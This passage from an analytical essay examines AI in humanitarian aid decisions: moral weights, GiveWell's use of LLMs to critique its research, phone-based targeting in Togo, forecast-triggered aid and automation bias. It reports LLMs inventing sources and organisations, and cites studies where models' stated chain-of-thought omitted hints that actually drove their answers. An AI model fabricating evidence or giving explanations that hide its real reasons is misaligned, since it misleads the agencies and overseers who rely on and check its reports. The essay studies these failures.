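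The survey also showed how hard it is to turn people's values into a number. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that a substantial share of respondents chose to save one more life however many people would otherwise receive cash. Taken literally, their answer gives life infinite weight, and a funder that adopted it would never pay for cash transfers while it could still save a life. The researchers worried that people might choose differently in reality. GiveWell commissioned new studies from IDinsight in 2025.

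A different method gives different weights. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes valuing extra consumption and averted deaths by how much they affect people's ratings of their own wellbeing. Someone still has to decide that self-reported wellbeing is what counts. Surveys can therefore show what recipients prefer or how satisfied they are, but not whether a funder should be guided by preferences, satisfaction or something else.

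### AI as a critic of the calculation

Since the effect, reach and cost are matters of fact, AI can look for mistakes in estimates of them. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how GiveWell asked LLMs to critique its research in six grant areas: water chlorination, treatment of acute malnutrition, syphilis screening in pregnancy, malaria vaccines, preventive malaria drugs and bed nets.

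Between May and September 2025, staff gave the models GiveWell's reports and internal documents, along with an AI-written review of the academic literature. They told each model to come up with 20 to 30 criticisms, check that each was new, estimate how much it would matter and keep the best 15. They tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT the most consistently useful. Each area took staff about 75 minutes, mostly to read the results.

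About 15% of the criticisms were useful. By December 2025, GiveWell's impression was that newer models had raised the share to around 30%, but it had not measured this systematically. Most of the rest were based on misunderstandings of GiveWell's work or would hardly have changed its conclusions. One criticism cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that did not exist, and another cited World Health Organization alerts that GiveWell thinks the model made up. The models also gave estimates, such as a 15 to 25% drop in cost-effectiveness, without a sound basis, perhaps because they could not work properly with GiveWell's large spreadsheets.

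Even so, staff picked out 17 issues worth following up across the six areas. They had already thought of 11 of these but hadn't included them in the documents they gave the models. The other six were new, or about one for every 75 minutes of staff time, though no one had investigated them yet.

The best of the new ones concerned malnutrition treatment. GiveWell had estimated its effect partly by comparing children's weight on admission and on discharge. But a child's weight goes up and down, and clinics admit children when it is low, so some would have gained weight anyway (an effect called regression to the mean). GiveWell did not know the size of the error, but suppose treated children gain 1 kg on average and would have gained 0.3 kg without treatment. The true effect is then 0.7 kg, and the simple comparison makes the programme look 43% more cost-effective than it is. GiveWell agreed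 that its estimates were probably too high, though it noted that they also left out some benefits, such as antibiotics and medical referrals.

GiveWell employs several trained economists, who would know about regression to the mean, but the AI pointed it out in a calculation that the staff had stopped questioning. It found little new about bed nets, which GiveWell has studied for years. An agency that has never built a cost-effectiveness model would probably gain more from AI criticism of its work than GiveWell did, but it would also have fewer people able to recognise a source the AI had invented.

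*AI Red Teaming at GiveWell* explains that GiveWell considered splitting the work between several AI agents but suspected that the gains would be marginal. A developer named Todd disagreed and built a six-stage system, which he describes in *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*. One agent divides the research into narrow questions, and others look for weaknesses in each. Another agent checks every citation and factual claim. The next runs calculations on GiveWell's actual spreadsheet to see which figure would change and by how much. Two agents then argue over each criticism, and a final one writes up those that survive. On water chlorination, 28 of 31 criticisms survived, and by Todd's count none had an invented source. The computing cost about $30.

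That 90% is not comparable with GiveWell's 15%. The 15% is the share of criticisms that GiveWell's staff judged worth their time, whereas the 90% is the share that passed the system's own filters, which the developer admits may be too lax. Readers of the post also pointed out that he had apparently switched from GPT to Claude, and that his agents might have read GiveWell's published results. Checking sources separately from searching for weaknesses is still a sensible remedy for invented evidence. A GiveWell employee replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, which did better than the original.

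Better design has not solved the whole problem. In a podcast recorded on 21 August 2026, GiveWell described an AI model that catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models under human oversight, replacing some tedious staff review. It reported "more limited success" with AI that criticises the research itself. A reviewer can check whether a spreadsheet cell is wrong, but deciding whether floods make chlorine less effective in the villages GiveWell funds requires evidence that may not exist.

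### Three models and a billion dollars

Wayan Vota, who writes about technology in development, let GPT, Claude and Gemini decide how to spend $1 billion. In *I Gave Frontier AI Models $1 Billion for Digital Health*, Vota (2026) told them that a donor wanted to spend the money quickly on digital health in poorer countries. All three concluded that the field could not absorb the money that fast. GPT put $250 million into digital health in stages and $500 million into the vaccine alliance Gavi. Claude moved $400 million to three charities that work on malaria and child nutrition. Gemini spread the spending over seven years.

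Gemini's plan linked to no sources and included a $100 million budget line built around an organisation that does not exist. Claude recommended a $20 million trial of AI support for clinicians in Nairobi but missed one that had already taken place at the same clinics. It also divided its $400 million by GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life saved to get 72,727 deaths averted. This calculation assumes the last dollar does as much good as the average one, though a charity may have to move into harder places as it grows. GPT calculated a similar average for Gavi but, for this reason, did not apply it to its own $500 million.

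One person ran this test on one narrow subject, using his own prompt and scoring rules. Even so, two models questioned the list of options, which a food agency rarely does. But the donor had asked for digital health, and sending the money to vaccines overrides that preference as well as correcting a mistake. None of the models could estimate how much an extra dollar spent on digital health would improve health, so none could complete the calculation for the donor's own field.

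### Finding the poorest in Togo

After an agency has chosen an intervention, it faces the same problem again when it decides which people to help. Togo's Novissi programme, the cash scheme that picked recipients by their phone use, had enough money for only 29% of the people in the areas it covered. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, measured how many of the poorest 29% each method would have missed. They did this for the actual programme in Togo's 100 poorest cantons (small districts), and for a simulated national one:

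| Method | Missed in the rural programme | Missed in the national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone data | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Formula based on a full household survey | No data | 37% |
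| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

Nowak's summary, cited earlier, compares the model's 53% with the formula's 37%, but these figures come from different populations. The fair comparison is 50% against 37%. Aiken and colleagues add that the formula would do worse in practice, because it becomes less accurate as the survey behind it ages. The phone model also becomes less accurate over time. When the model or the phone data was about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10 to 14%, which nearly cancelled the model's advantage over choosing by area.

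The phone model did not always beat the methods open to the government. In the national simulation, giving the money to farm workers would have done slightly better without any machine learning, though neither method was accurate. The rural figures also leave out people without access to a phone, who could not receive the payments and may well have been among the poorest.

An error rate also has weights built into it. Missing a family with nothing counts as no worse than missing one just inside the poorest 29%, and helping a family just above the line earns no credit. Using an error rate also assumes that the aim is to reach the poorest. The Togolese government had chosen that aim, and the researchers built the model to serve it.

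### The poorest or those who gain most

Another possible aim is to help the people whose lives would improve most, who are often not the poorest. A family with a little land and a healthy adult may turn a grant into a lasting income, while a widow too ill to work may spend it on food and be as poor as before within months.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, measured the conflict between helping the poorest and helping those who would gain most in a large trial of cash grants in rural Kenya. Using data on 4,749 eligible households, they trained machine-learning models to predict how poor each household would be without a grant and how much it would gain from one. The half predicted to be poorest consumed 45% less per person than the half predicted to gain most, but the grants' effect on consumption was 64% larger in the second group.

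Haushofer and colleagues then asked which households a planner should choose if extra consumption matters more to people who have less. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that choosing by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". They studied one programme in one place, and measured success mainly by consumption, assets and income. A planner who cared most about preventing destitution this month could reasonably choose differently. In their working paper, they also suggest using different programmes for different people, such as cash for those who can invest it and, for the poorest, other help to remove whatever holds them back.

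An agency can follow this advice only if it can predict who will gain most, which is much harder than predicting who is poor. A survey can measure poverty, but a family's gain is a treatment effect, which nobody can observe directly. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared the two approaches in five randomised trials, including grants to very poor families in India and a job-training scheme. Choosing people by their expected gain did much more good when the predictions were accurate, even for a planner who strongly favoured the worst-off. But Sharma and Wilder had to simulate that accuracy by giving the model part of the results in advance, because the data collected in most of the trials were not good enough to achieve it.

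So an agency with ordinary data has a practical reason to choose whom to help by how poor they are, whatever its values, but that reason is not evidence that the poorest gain most.

An agency could also give an LLM the case files and ask it who should get help first. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real records of homeless households in St. Louis. The models compared households two at a time, and the researchers combined the answers into a full ranking. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the city's official vulnerability scores. The researchers ran the models on their own computers to keep the records private, which ruled out the strongest commercial systems, and newer models may be more consistent. But the prompt did not specify whether to favour the most vulnerable or those most likely to do well. Without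 that instruction, a model has to weigh the two itself, and may do so differently each time.

### Learning weights from people's choices

Nowak's AllotNet, the design for ranking households introduced earlier, would take its weights from the public through Allot, an online study in six languages. Participants work through 27 dilemmas about aid, and in each one the budget is too small to help everyone. Software scores each option on seven criteria, which participants do not see while choosing.

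The model assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher total score, where each criterion's score counts according to its weight. For two households, X and Y:

P(choose X) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

If X is one point hungrier than Y and otherwise identical, and 73% of people choose X, the weight on hunger is 1. If 88% choose X, the weight is 2. Training repeats this across many choices and all the criteria at once, until the weights fit what people chose as closely as possible. (Hunger is only an example here, since Nowak is keeping the real criteria secret until 2030 so that they do not influence participants.)

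Nobody knows the true weights behind real people's choices, so AllotNet's estimates can't be checked against them. Nowak therefore simulated a population with known weights, had it answer the dilemmas and checked whether AllotNet could recover those weights. The simulation produced 5.6 million sessions and 104 million responses. AllotNet put the seven criteria in the right order and passed all 16 planned checks, though Nowak acknowledges that two are weaker than their titles suggest.

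The test shows that the method works if people choose roughly as the simulation assumes, but it provides no evidence about what people value. When Nowak examined the real data in August 2026, he found 206 responses from 12 people, mostly colleagues and acquaintances, and excluded them all. The study also does not recruit vulnerable people, so if it succeeds, its weights will come largely from people who do not depend on aid. GiveWell's survey in Ghana and Kenya asked people whom aid decisions affect much more directly.

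AllotNet's most useful idea is to use more than one set of weights to describe participants' preferences. Suppose half the participants strongly favour older people and the other half favour the young just as strongly. The average weight on age is zero, so a planner using it would ignore age even though every participant wanted it to count.

Averaging can also make the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose 60% of people rank three villages X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. A common way of learning from such comparisons, when the model cannot tell the groups apart, ends up ranking each option by how often it beats the others:

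| Village | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Village Y comes first, although most people would rather help X. If the agency removes Z from the list, X beats Y by 60 to 40. Including Z therefore changes which of the other two villages gets help, even though nobody put Z first.

AllotNet keeps eight sets of weights and estimates which mixture fits each participant, using details such as country and language. This keeps the disagreement visible but does not resolve it, because a budget needs a single ranking and someone must still choose the weights that produce it. Nowak also makes a moral choice before that point. The model learns how much people favour their own group, and Nowak's setting for real decisions then switches that preference off. Most people would approve, but the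 public's choices then count only when the designer finds them acceptable.

AllotNet also contains a weight that nobody voted for. Its planner scores a package of aid by how far it closes a household's gap, regardless of how many people live there, but the cost rises with household size. Meeting the needs of eight adults costs about 3.2 times as much as meeting those of two, before fixed costs, and earns the same score. The planner therefore ranks the large household far behind the small one, even though helping the large one costs less per person. Nowak reports this flaw, but an agency that checked only the weights on the seven criteria would miss it.

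### Whether a moral choice can be coded

Mukesh Kapila, who once led the UN's humanitarian work in Sudan, rejects the whole approach in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (The National, 2026). He argues that AI cannot settle disputes between values. People agree that aid should save lives, but they disagree about whose lives and how. He considers choosing a moral act that is "impossible to code into an algorithm".

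Agencies have been writing choices about whose needs come first into rules for decades. A rule that gives aid to families with an income below $2 a day gives some needs more weight than others, and so does a form that awards three points for a disabled child and one for a leaking roof. Kapila himself describes aid workers' severity scores and spreadsheets as "a kind of AI run by hand".

Economists can work backwards from a rule to the weights that would justify it. If a programme puts a family that would gain 3 units ahead of one that would gain 4, at the same cost, its ranking makes sense only if a unit to the first family counts at least 1.33 times as much. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) applied this reasoning to PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty programme in Mexico. PROGRESA put indigenous households ahead of others, but those households also gained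 much more from it. Once the researchers accounted for these larger gains, the ranking implied no extra weight on indigenous households, and possibly less weight than on others. It did imply extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated families.

Björkegren and colleagues also reversed the calculation to find which households a government with other values should favour. A government that cared only about schooling should have put richer households first, and one that cared only about consumption should have favoured indigenous ones. Officials who disagree about who deserves help could use results like these to discuss what the programme is for. The method needs good estimates of who gains, usually from a trial. The weights it finds fit a ranking, but they may not reflect the reasons of the people who designed that ranking.

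This evidence shows that such choices can be coded, but it doesn't resolve all of Kapila's concerns. He also objects that software favours whatever is easy to count, and that a model trained on past decisions will recommend little for forgotten crises because they received little before. AllotNet's treatment of large families is an example of the first problem, and a model trained to imitate the agencies in Maxwell and colleagues' study would be an example of the second.

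Predictions can also change whose needs people put first. Pokharel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kube and colleagues, in which 458 people decided which of two homeless households should get the more intensive help. After seeing an algorithm's estimate of who was likely to become homeless again, undecided people became more likely to choose the household with better prospects over the more vulnerable one, although the estimate did not advise them whom to favour. So even if an agency buys only a forecast and leaves the moral choice to its staff, the forecast may change what they choose.

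A caseworker deciding without a written rule can notice that a family's form leaves out the grandmother who feeds everyone, but can also favour a neighbour. In research cited by Pokharel and colleagues, caseworkers used their discretion to give intensive help to some less vulnerable households that gained more from it. They may have known something the scores did not capture. But the weights behind such decisions are harder to inspect than PROGRESA's, since nobody wrote down a ranking.

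Kapila is right that the weights cannot come from the machine. An LLM can propose a set and defend it fluently, but it could also defend a different set if asked. In the cases here, people supplied the values. The Togolese government chose to put the poorest first, and GiveWell chose how much to rely on the views of 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya. Once someone has written down the weights, the villagers in programme B can at least find out that a benefit to them counts 1.5 times as much as one to the townspeople, and that they would have needed a weight of 1.67.

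## Releasing aid automatically when a forecast crosses a threshold

A river may flood within days of the first warning, so some agencies decide how to respond before the flood season begins. They agree on which forecast to watch, what threshold it must cross, what help to give and who will pay. When the forecast crosses that threshold, they release the money without deciding again whether to help. Aid workers call this anticipatory action, and it is the clearest existing case of aid that follows directly from a model's output.

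Anticipatory action is still small. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) counted 146 activations in 54 countries, worth almost $120 million. That is less than 1% of what donor governments gave in humanitarian aid that year. But the number of schemes ready for use rose from 154 to 262 in a year.

### What agencies agree in advance

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF, 2025) lists four parts of a scheme: a trigger (the threshold that releases the money), a plan of action, money arranged in advance and a way of learning from the results. *Anticipatory action* (2022), a paper by OCHA staff, gives an example for drought in Chad. Each month from March to June, the agencies check the rainfall forecast for July to September. They act if it gives at least a 42.5% probability of below-average rain across at least a fifth of the region. As a fallback,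 they check in September whether plant growth has dropped to 80% of its long-term average. The designers estimated that the forecast would meet its threshold about one year in four.

A trigger doesn't need AI, or even a forecast. In January 2026, CERF released $5 million in Niger because of the measured water level of the Niger River, as Larsen (2026) reports in *Niger activates its anticipatory action framework as flood risks rise*.

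By May 2026, CERF had committed $133.2 million to 24 climate-related schemes, according to its *Climate Action Account* (2026). It pays for them from the same pool that funds ordinary emergencies, rather than from a separate account where the money might lie idle for years.

Early that summer, forecasters increasingly agreed that an El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall in many countries, was developing, and they saw a significant risk that it would be strong. OCHA's *El Niño 2026–2027* (2026) reported that five drought schemes had already met their triggers and paid out $17.4 million. The scheme in Chad covered 200,000 people, and its plan included cash, water-point repairs and drought-tolerant seed. OCHA expected most of the hunger from a failed 2026 harvest to appear only in the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet say how much the early help achieved.

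### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose that acting before a flood costs $2 million and averts $8 million of losses if the flood comes. If it doesn't come, the agency has spent the $2 million for nothing. Where p is the probability of a flood, acting is worthwhile on average when

p × $8 million > $2 million, so p > 2 ÷ 8 = 25%

The general rule is to act when the probability of the shock exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. If an agency can spend $2 million to avert an $8 million loss, the threshold is 25%. At a probability of 30%, acting averts an average of $2.4 million, which is more than it costs. At 20% it averts only $1.6 million, so the agency should wait.

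Each action has its own threshold. A radio warning that costs $20,000 and would avert $1 million of losses in a disaster is worth broadcasting whenever the probability of that disaster is above 2%. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method for matching actions to forecasts in this way, given that some warnings will be wrong.

A warning can be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the agency acts and no flood comes. In a miss, the flood comes and the agency has not acted. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. The table shows invented results for three thresholds over 100 rainy seasons, 20 of which bring a severe flood:

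| Threshold | Times the agency acts | Floods caught | False alarms | Misses | Cost of aid | Losses it could have averted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 19 | 31 | 1 | $100m | $8m | $108m |
| Middle | 30 | 15 | 15 | 5 | $60m | $40m | $100m |
| High | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | $24m | $80m | $104m |

Never acting would cost $160 million, and acting every season would cost $200 million. The middle threshold costs the least, even though half of its warnings are false alarms. An agency that raised the threshold after a few embarrassing false alarms could easily end up worse off.

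The $8 million is an estimate. If the true figure is somewhere between $5 million and $10 million, the right threshold could be anywhere from 40% (at $5 million) to 20% (at $10 million). In *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues therefore want agencies to check that a threshold still makes sense across the plausible range of costs and losses.

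### When the model's probability is wrong

Now suppose that a model gives a 30% chance of flooding when the true chance is 15%. The forecast is above the 25% threshold, so the agency spends $2 million, but this averts an average of 0.15 × $8 million = $1.2 million in losses. The agency wastes an average of $800,000 per warning.

A model can make this mistake and still get an excellent score. Doubling every probability would not change the order in which it ranks districts by risk. A measure such as PR-AUC, which Machefer and colleagues used for their hunger forecasts, depends only on that order, so the score would stay the same even though a trigger depends on the probability itself.

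An agency with enough past forecasts can correct the error. It can look up how often floods followed each level of warning, then set the trigger at the level where they followed 25% of the time. But severe floods are rare, and even 20 warnings that each give a 30% chance of flooding may not reveal the mistake. If the true probability is 30%, six floods will follow those 20 warnings on average, but three or fewer will follow about 11% of the time. Three is also the average number of floods if the true probability is only 15%.

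*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) offers a more useful test than a general accuracy score. It compares a decision-maker's expected losses from following a model with those from relying on how often the event happened in the past. The result depends on the ratio of cost to loss, so a model can be worth using for one action and worse than the historical average for another.

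Agencies also limit the loss from false alarms by choosing help that is useful even if the shock never arrives, which they call a "no regrets" approach. If $2 million in cash grants does $1.2 million of good even in a dry year, a false alarm wastes only $800,000. A flood raises the benefit to $8 million, a gain of $6.8 million, so the threshold for acting falls to 0.8 ÷ 6.8, or about 12%. A true probability of 15% would then justify acting. This calculation leaves out the good the agency could have done by spending the money on people whom a flood did reach.

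### What happened when forecasts released money

In 2019, CERF's cash for flooded households in Bangladesh arrived 100 days after the water peaked. The following year, the World Food Programme (WFP) tried paying households before the peak, as Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Importance of Being Early?*. On 4 July 2020, forecasts put the chance of a roughly one-in-five-year flow on the Jamuna River above 50%. That met a "readiness" trigger, and staff began phoning households to check their details. On 11 July, the five-day forecast put the river at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level, which released the money. WFP sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' spending on food, to each of 23,434 households. On average, the cash arrived seven days before the water peaked where they lived.

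Three months later, children in about 84% of the households selected for payment had eaten three meals the previous day, compared with 80% in similar households not selected. Paid households were also 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. Pople and colleagues could not run a randomised trial, so their comparison group was households on the same lists that had no working account with the one mobile-money company WFP used. These households had slightly less schooling. The study compared cash with no cash, so it can't show that early cash is better than late cash.

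In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 438 villages in Nepal and Bangladesh to receive cash either within days of the flood's peak or at least a month later. Both groups received the same amount. While the later villages were still waiting, people in the early ones scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and reported life satisfaction 0.18 standard deviations higher. After the later villages were paid, the two groups did equally well.

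But WFP had chosen all the recipients before the flood, so the trial did not measure what happens when a forecast leads an agency to send money to the wrong place. That happened in Mozambique in March 2023. The charity GiveDirectly had enrolled villages in one district and was watching Google's river forecasts as Cyclone Freddy approached. When the forecasts predicted dangerous water levels, GiveDirectly sent $225 to each of 4,183 people in 11 villages, about $940,000 in all. Severe flooding did not reach those villages, but it did reach nearby ones that the charity had not enrolled.

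GiveDirectly's staff could see that the cyclone would probably hit hardest far to the north, but they had enrolled nobody there and could not redirect the money. A better river forecast would have prevented the false alarm but would not have helped the people in the cyclone's path. The charity defended the payments by saying that 90% of recipients had lived through a significant flood in the previous year and needed the money anyway.

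GiveDirectly tried again in Nigeria's Kogi state in 2024, using Google's Flood Hub, which forecasts floods with AI. *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (GiveDirectly, 2025) says that the trigger was a forecast of flooding across 20% of a community's land. Staff compared the forecasts each day with residents' reports of the water level. The charity paid 3,250 people $105 each at least two weeks before the flood peaked on 21 October, and flooding reached all 53 communities it had chosen. Another 1,400 people received their money three days after the peak because staff had stopped payments in two wards to sort out identity problems.

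GiveDirectly also reports that the share of recipients short of food fell from 97% to 7%. This is weak evidence that the early payment helped, because there was no comparison group, recipients later received another $210, and some would have recovered anyway once the water went down.

The UN used Flood Hub on a larger scale in Adamawa state in September 2025, alongside the Global Flood Awareness System, an EU forecasting service. The trigger released $7 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025). Within 72 hours, WFP had sent cash to more than 83,500 people (WFP's own summary gives 73,370). The flood came as forecast, but the trigger's accuracy made no difference to most of the people affected. The scheme covered four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region, according to WFP.

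### Judgement exercised beforehand

In all these cases, people had chosen the hazard, the places, the threshold and the form of help months earlier. Nigeria's water and weather agencies still confirmed the forecast in Adamawa before the money was released, but the case for helping was already settled.

Some of the choices made in designing a trigger are moral. OCHA's staff acknowledge in *Anticipatory action* that the consequences of being wrong are "embedded in the trigger", whose settings reflect which error the designers would rather avoid. How the designers measure losses also affects who gets help. Suppose early action could save $8 million of property from a flood in a town, but only $4 million in poorer villages with the same number of people. If acting costs $2 million in either place, an agency that counts losses in dollars will act when the probability of a flood reaches 25% in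 the town, but only when it reaches 50% in the villages. The poorer people then have to wait for a stronger warning, even if nobody decided that they should.

Planning in advance removes some of the faults that Maxwell and colleagues found in emergency decisions. Before the emergency begins, agencies have time to argue about the response and agree with donors on who will receive money and for what. OCHA asked people in Malawi, Nepal and the Philippines what help they would want and when, a question that hurried agencies often skip. But a food agency can write its usual food parcels into the plan and then repeat that choice every time a flood forecast crosses the threshold.

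Getting governments and donors to commit can be harder than forecasting. In the Philippines, audit rules made it difficult for local authorities to spend disaster money before a storm struck, so some of it went unspent. *From Pilot to Policy* (Katch, 2026) describes how a 2025 law changed this. Outside help could previously take more than six months to reach Cuba, but in 2025 agencies activated a $4 million scheme there five days before Hurricane Melissa hit.

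### Why wars are harder than floods

Floods and storms suit triggers because forecasters can test their models on long records of rivers and weather, and because publishing a threshold doesn't affect whether a flood or storm happens. In a conflict, people may try to reach or avoid the threshold. If an agency promised to send food once 20,000 people had fled to a town, an armed group that wanted the food might drive people there, and a government that wanted to hide the fighting might report 19,000. Economic collapses are harder to forecast because they are rare in any one country and differ in their causes, so a model has few comparable cases to learn from.

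The right response is also clearer for a flood than for hunger. A family in the flood's path can use cash to move animals or buy food before the shops close. A forecast of hunger could trigger aid too, but the three districts described earlier, one with a failed harvest, one with a price spike and one with a blockade, would all cross the same threshold and need different help. In a Somalia study cited in *Anticipatory action*, food insecurity captured the combined effect of several shocks but did not show which actions would address them.

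Anticipatory action is still possible during conflict. Fragile and conflict-affected countries accounted for almost 40% of activations in 2024 and two-thirds of the money, according to ReliefWeb's *Anticipatory action in fragile and conflict-affected settings* (2025). The shocks described in the report are mainly predictable ones, such as floods, droughts and disease outbreaks, rather than the fighting itself.

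Where no numerical threshold works, Chatham House recommends qualitative benchmarks. An agency might agree to act when traders start leaving a town. This is sensible, but somebody then has to judge whether a few closed shops meet that benchmark, so the agency again makes part of its decision during the crisis.

### If AI also chose the response

AI could extend these schemes without changing them much. *Averting Crises* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI that automates both triggers and guidance such as decision trees, so that approved action can start at once. For example, a scheme might specify cash if the market is open and food if it is closed, and a model could use satellite images and traders' messages to determine whether it is open. People would still have approved both responses beforehand, and they could check the model's answer by visiting the market.

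An AI that devised its own response would have to predict treatment effects as well. Suppose it considers two options that each cost $2 million. It estimates that cash would avert $8 million of losses in a flood and that moving livestock and grain to higher ground would avert $9 million. Because the costs are equal, the second option looks better at every probability of flooding. The ranking depends entirely on the two estimates of loss averted, so even a perfect flood forecast would not show whether it was right. Errors as large as those LLMs made in Vivalt's tests could easily reverse a ranking this close.

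The agency would also struggle to find such mistakes, since it would see the results of only the option it used. A practical compromise is to have an LLM propose responses months before the season, so that staff have time to ask local people about them, test some in randomised trials and add the best to the approved list. The automatic release would then still depend on a forecast that can soon be checked against the river's level.

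## Relying on analysis that people cannot check

An agency sees the results of only the response it carries out, so it cannot judge an LLM's recommendation by results alone. Staff can instead look at how the LLM reached its advice, but they often cannot follow or check the steps from the data to the conclusion. Experiments with doctors, caseworkers and bank staff suggest that people who have to approve analysis they cannot check let through many of its errors and reject much of its good advice.

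### What makes an analysis opaque

Some models are too complex for people to follow, even with every line of their code. Pokharel and colleagues had small LLMs rank homeless households, then had to fit a simpler statistical model to the rankings to find out what had influenced them. When the same LLM ranked the same households twice, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.13, where 1 means an identical order. Moving between other people's sofas had the largest influence on a household's rank in the first run, while living in a car had the largest influence in the second.

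Other models are secret. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish the models' full workings, and a vendor may refuse to disclose even a scoring formula simple enough to check by hand. Officials could check that formula if the vendor published it, but publishing the billions of numbers inside an LLM would not make the model understandable.

Users may also be unable to inspect the data. A Togolese official who wanted to know why the phone model had not selected a widow would have needed her call records, which ought to be private. Sometimes there is too much data to read. Data Friendly Space's *GANNET SituationHub*, a website that summarises crises for aid workers, advertises an AI that analyses data from "thousands of trusted sources".

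LLMs can explain any recommendation in clear prose, but the explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer, and a reader can't tell from the prose whether it does.

### Whether an LLM's stated reasons are the real ones

Many LLMs write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and they often test it by changing something that should not affect the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut models' accuracy by up to 36%. The order never appeared in the models' reasoning, which justified whichever answer they gave.

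In tests, models have often adopted an answer hinted at in the question without mentioning the hint, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). An aid agency can easily give such a hint by accident, for example if a food agency begins its request by describing its warehouses and lorries. The LLM could then lean towards food aid while its explanation discusses only the local market.

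Newer models' reasoning seems more faithful, though not reliably so. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason before answering gave substantially more faithful reasoning than models without that training, but it tested only one type of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right, and that at other times the model settles on its answer early and keeps writing. If so, an LLM's stated reasoning is probably a better guide to how it calculated how much grain a district needs than to why it recommended cash over food.

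An explanation can omit an influence on the model's answer and still be accurate in what it does say. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model may leave out an influence because it has limited room to write. A donor would still be misled if the missing influence had decided the answer.

An agency can test for hidden influences without seeing inside the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on making LLMs more consistent, describes changing the factors the model called decisive and checking whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose an LLM recommends food for the price-spike district because three wholesalers control the grain. If staff edit the case description so that twenty wholesalers compete, the LLM should switch to cash. If it still recommends food, or switches when staff change only the agency's name, its stated reason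 was not the real one.

An explanation can contain a good argument even if it does not reflect how the LLM reached its recommendation. Staff can visit the market and count the wholesalers, and if there are three, the argument for food holds. But the visit checks only the claims in the explanation. It will not reveal a closed bridge that the LLM ignored, or show whether the LLM will reason the same way about the next district.

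### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In online experiments in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that lay people given an algorithm's risk scores could not judge the accuracy of the scores or of their own predictions. Professionals have since shown much the same weakness.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from charities in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance so that their accuracy varied between caseworkers, from 53% to 100%.

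The chatbots helped overall. Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own and 70% with suggestions. But a wrong suggestion did great damage, especially on questions that most caseworkers could have answered without help. The first three columns of figures below come from the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column follows from them and gives the share of suggestions that would have to be right for the chatbot to help more than it harms:

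| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

For the easy questions, a chatbot that is right with probability q helps when

q × 85.4 + (1 − q) × 29.7 > 75.0, so q > 0.81

There were only four easy questions, so the 81% is a rough estimate. But the pattern is plausible, because people who already know the answer gain little from good advice and can lose a lot from bad advice. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions and 76% on open-ended versions of some of them. An aid agency might therefore benefit more from using an LLM on unfamiliar problems than on those its staff handle every week.

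The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even with chatbots that were at least 96% accurate, they answered only 76% of questions correctly. They could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's actual accuracy and their estimate of it was close to zero, at 0.04.

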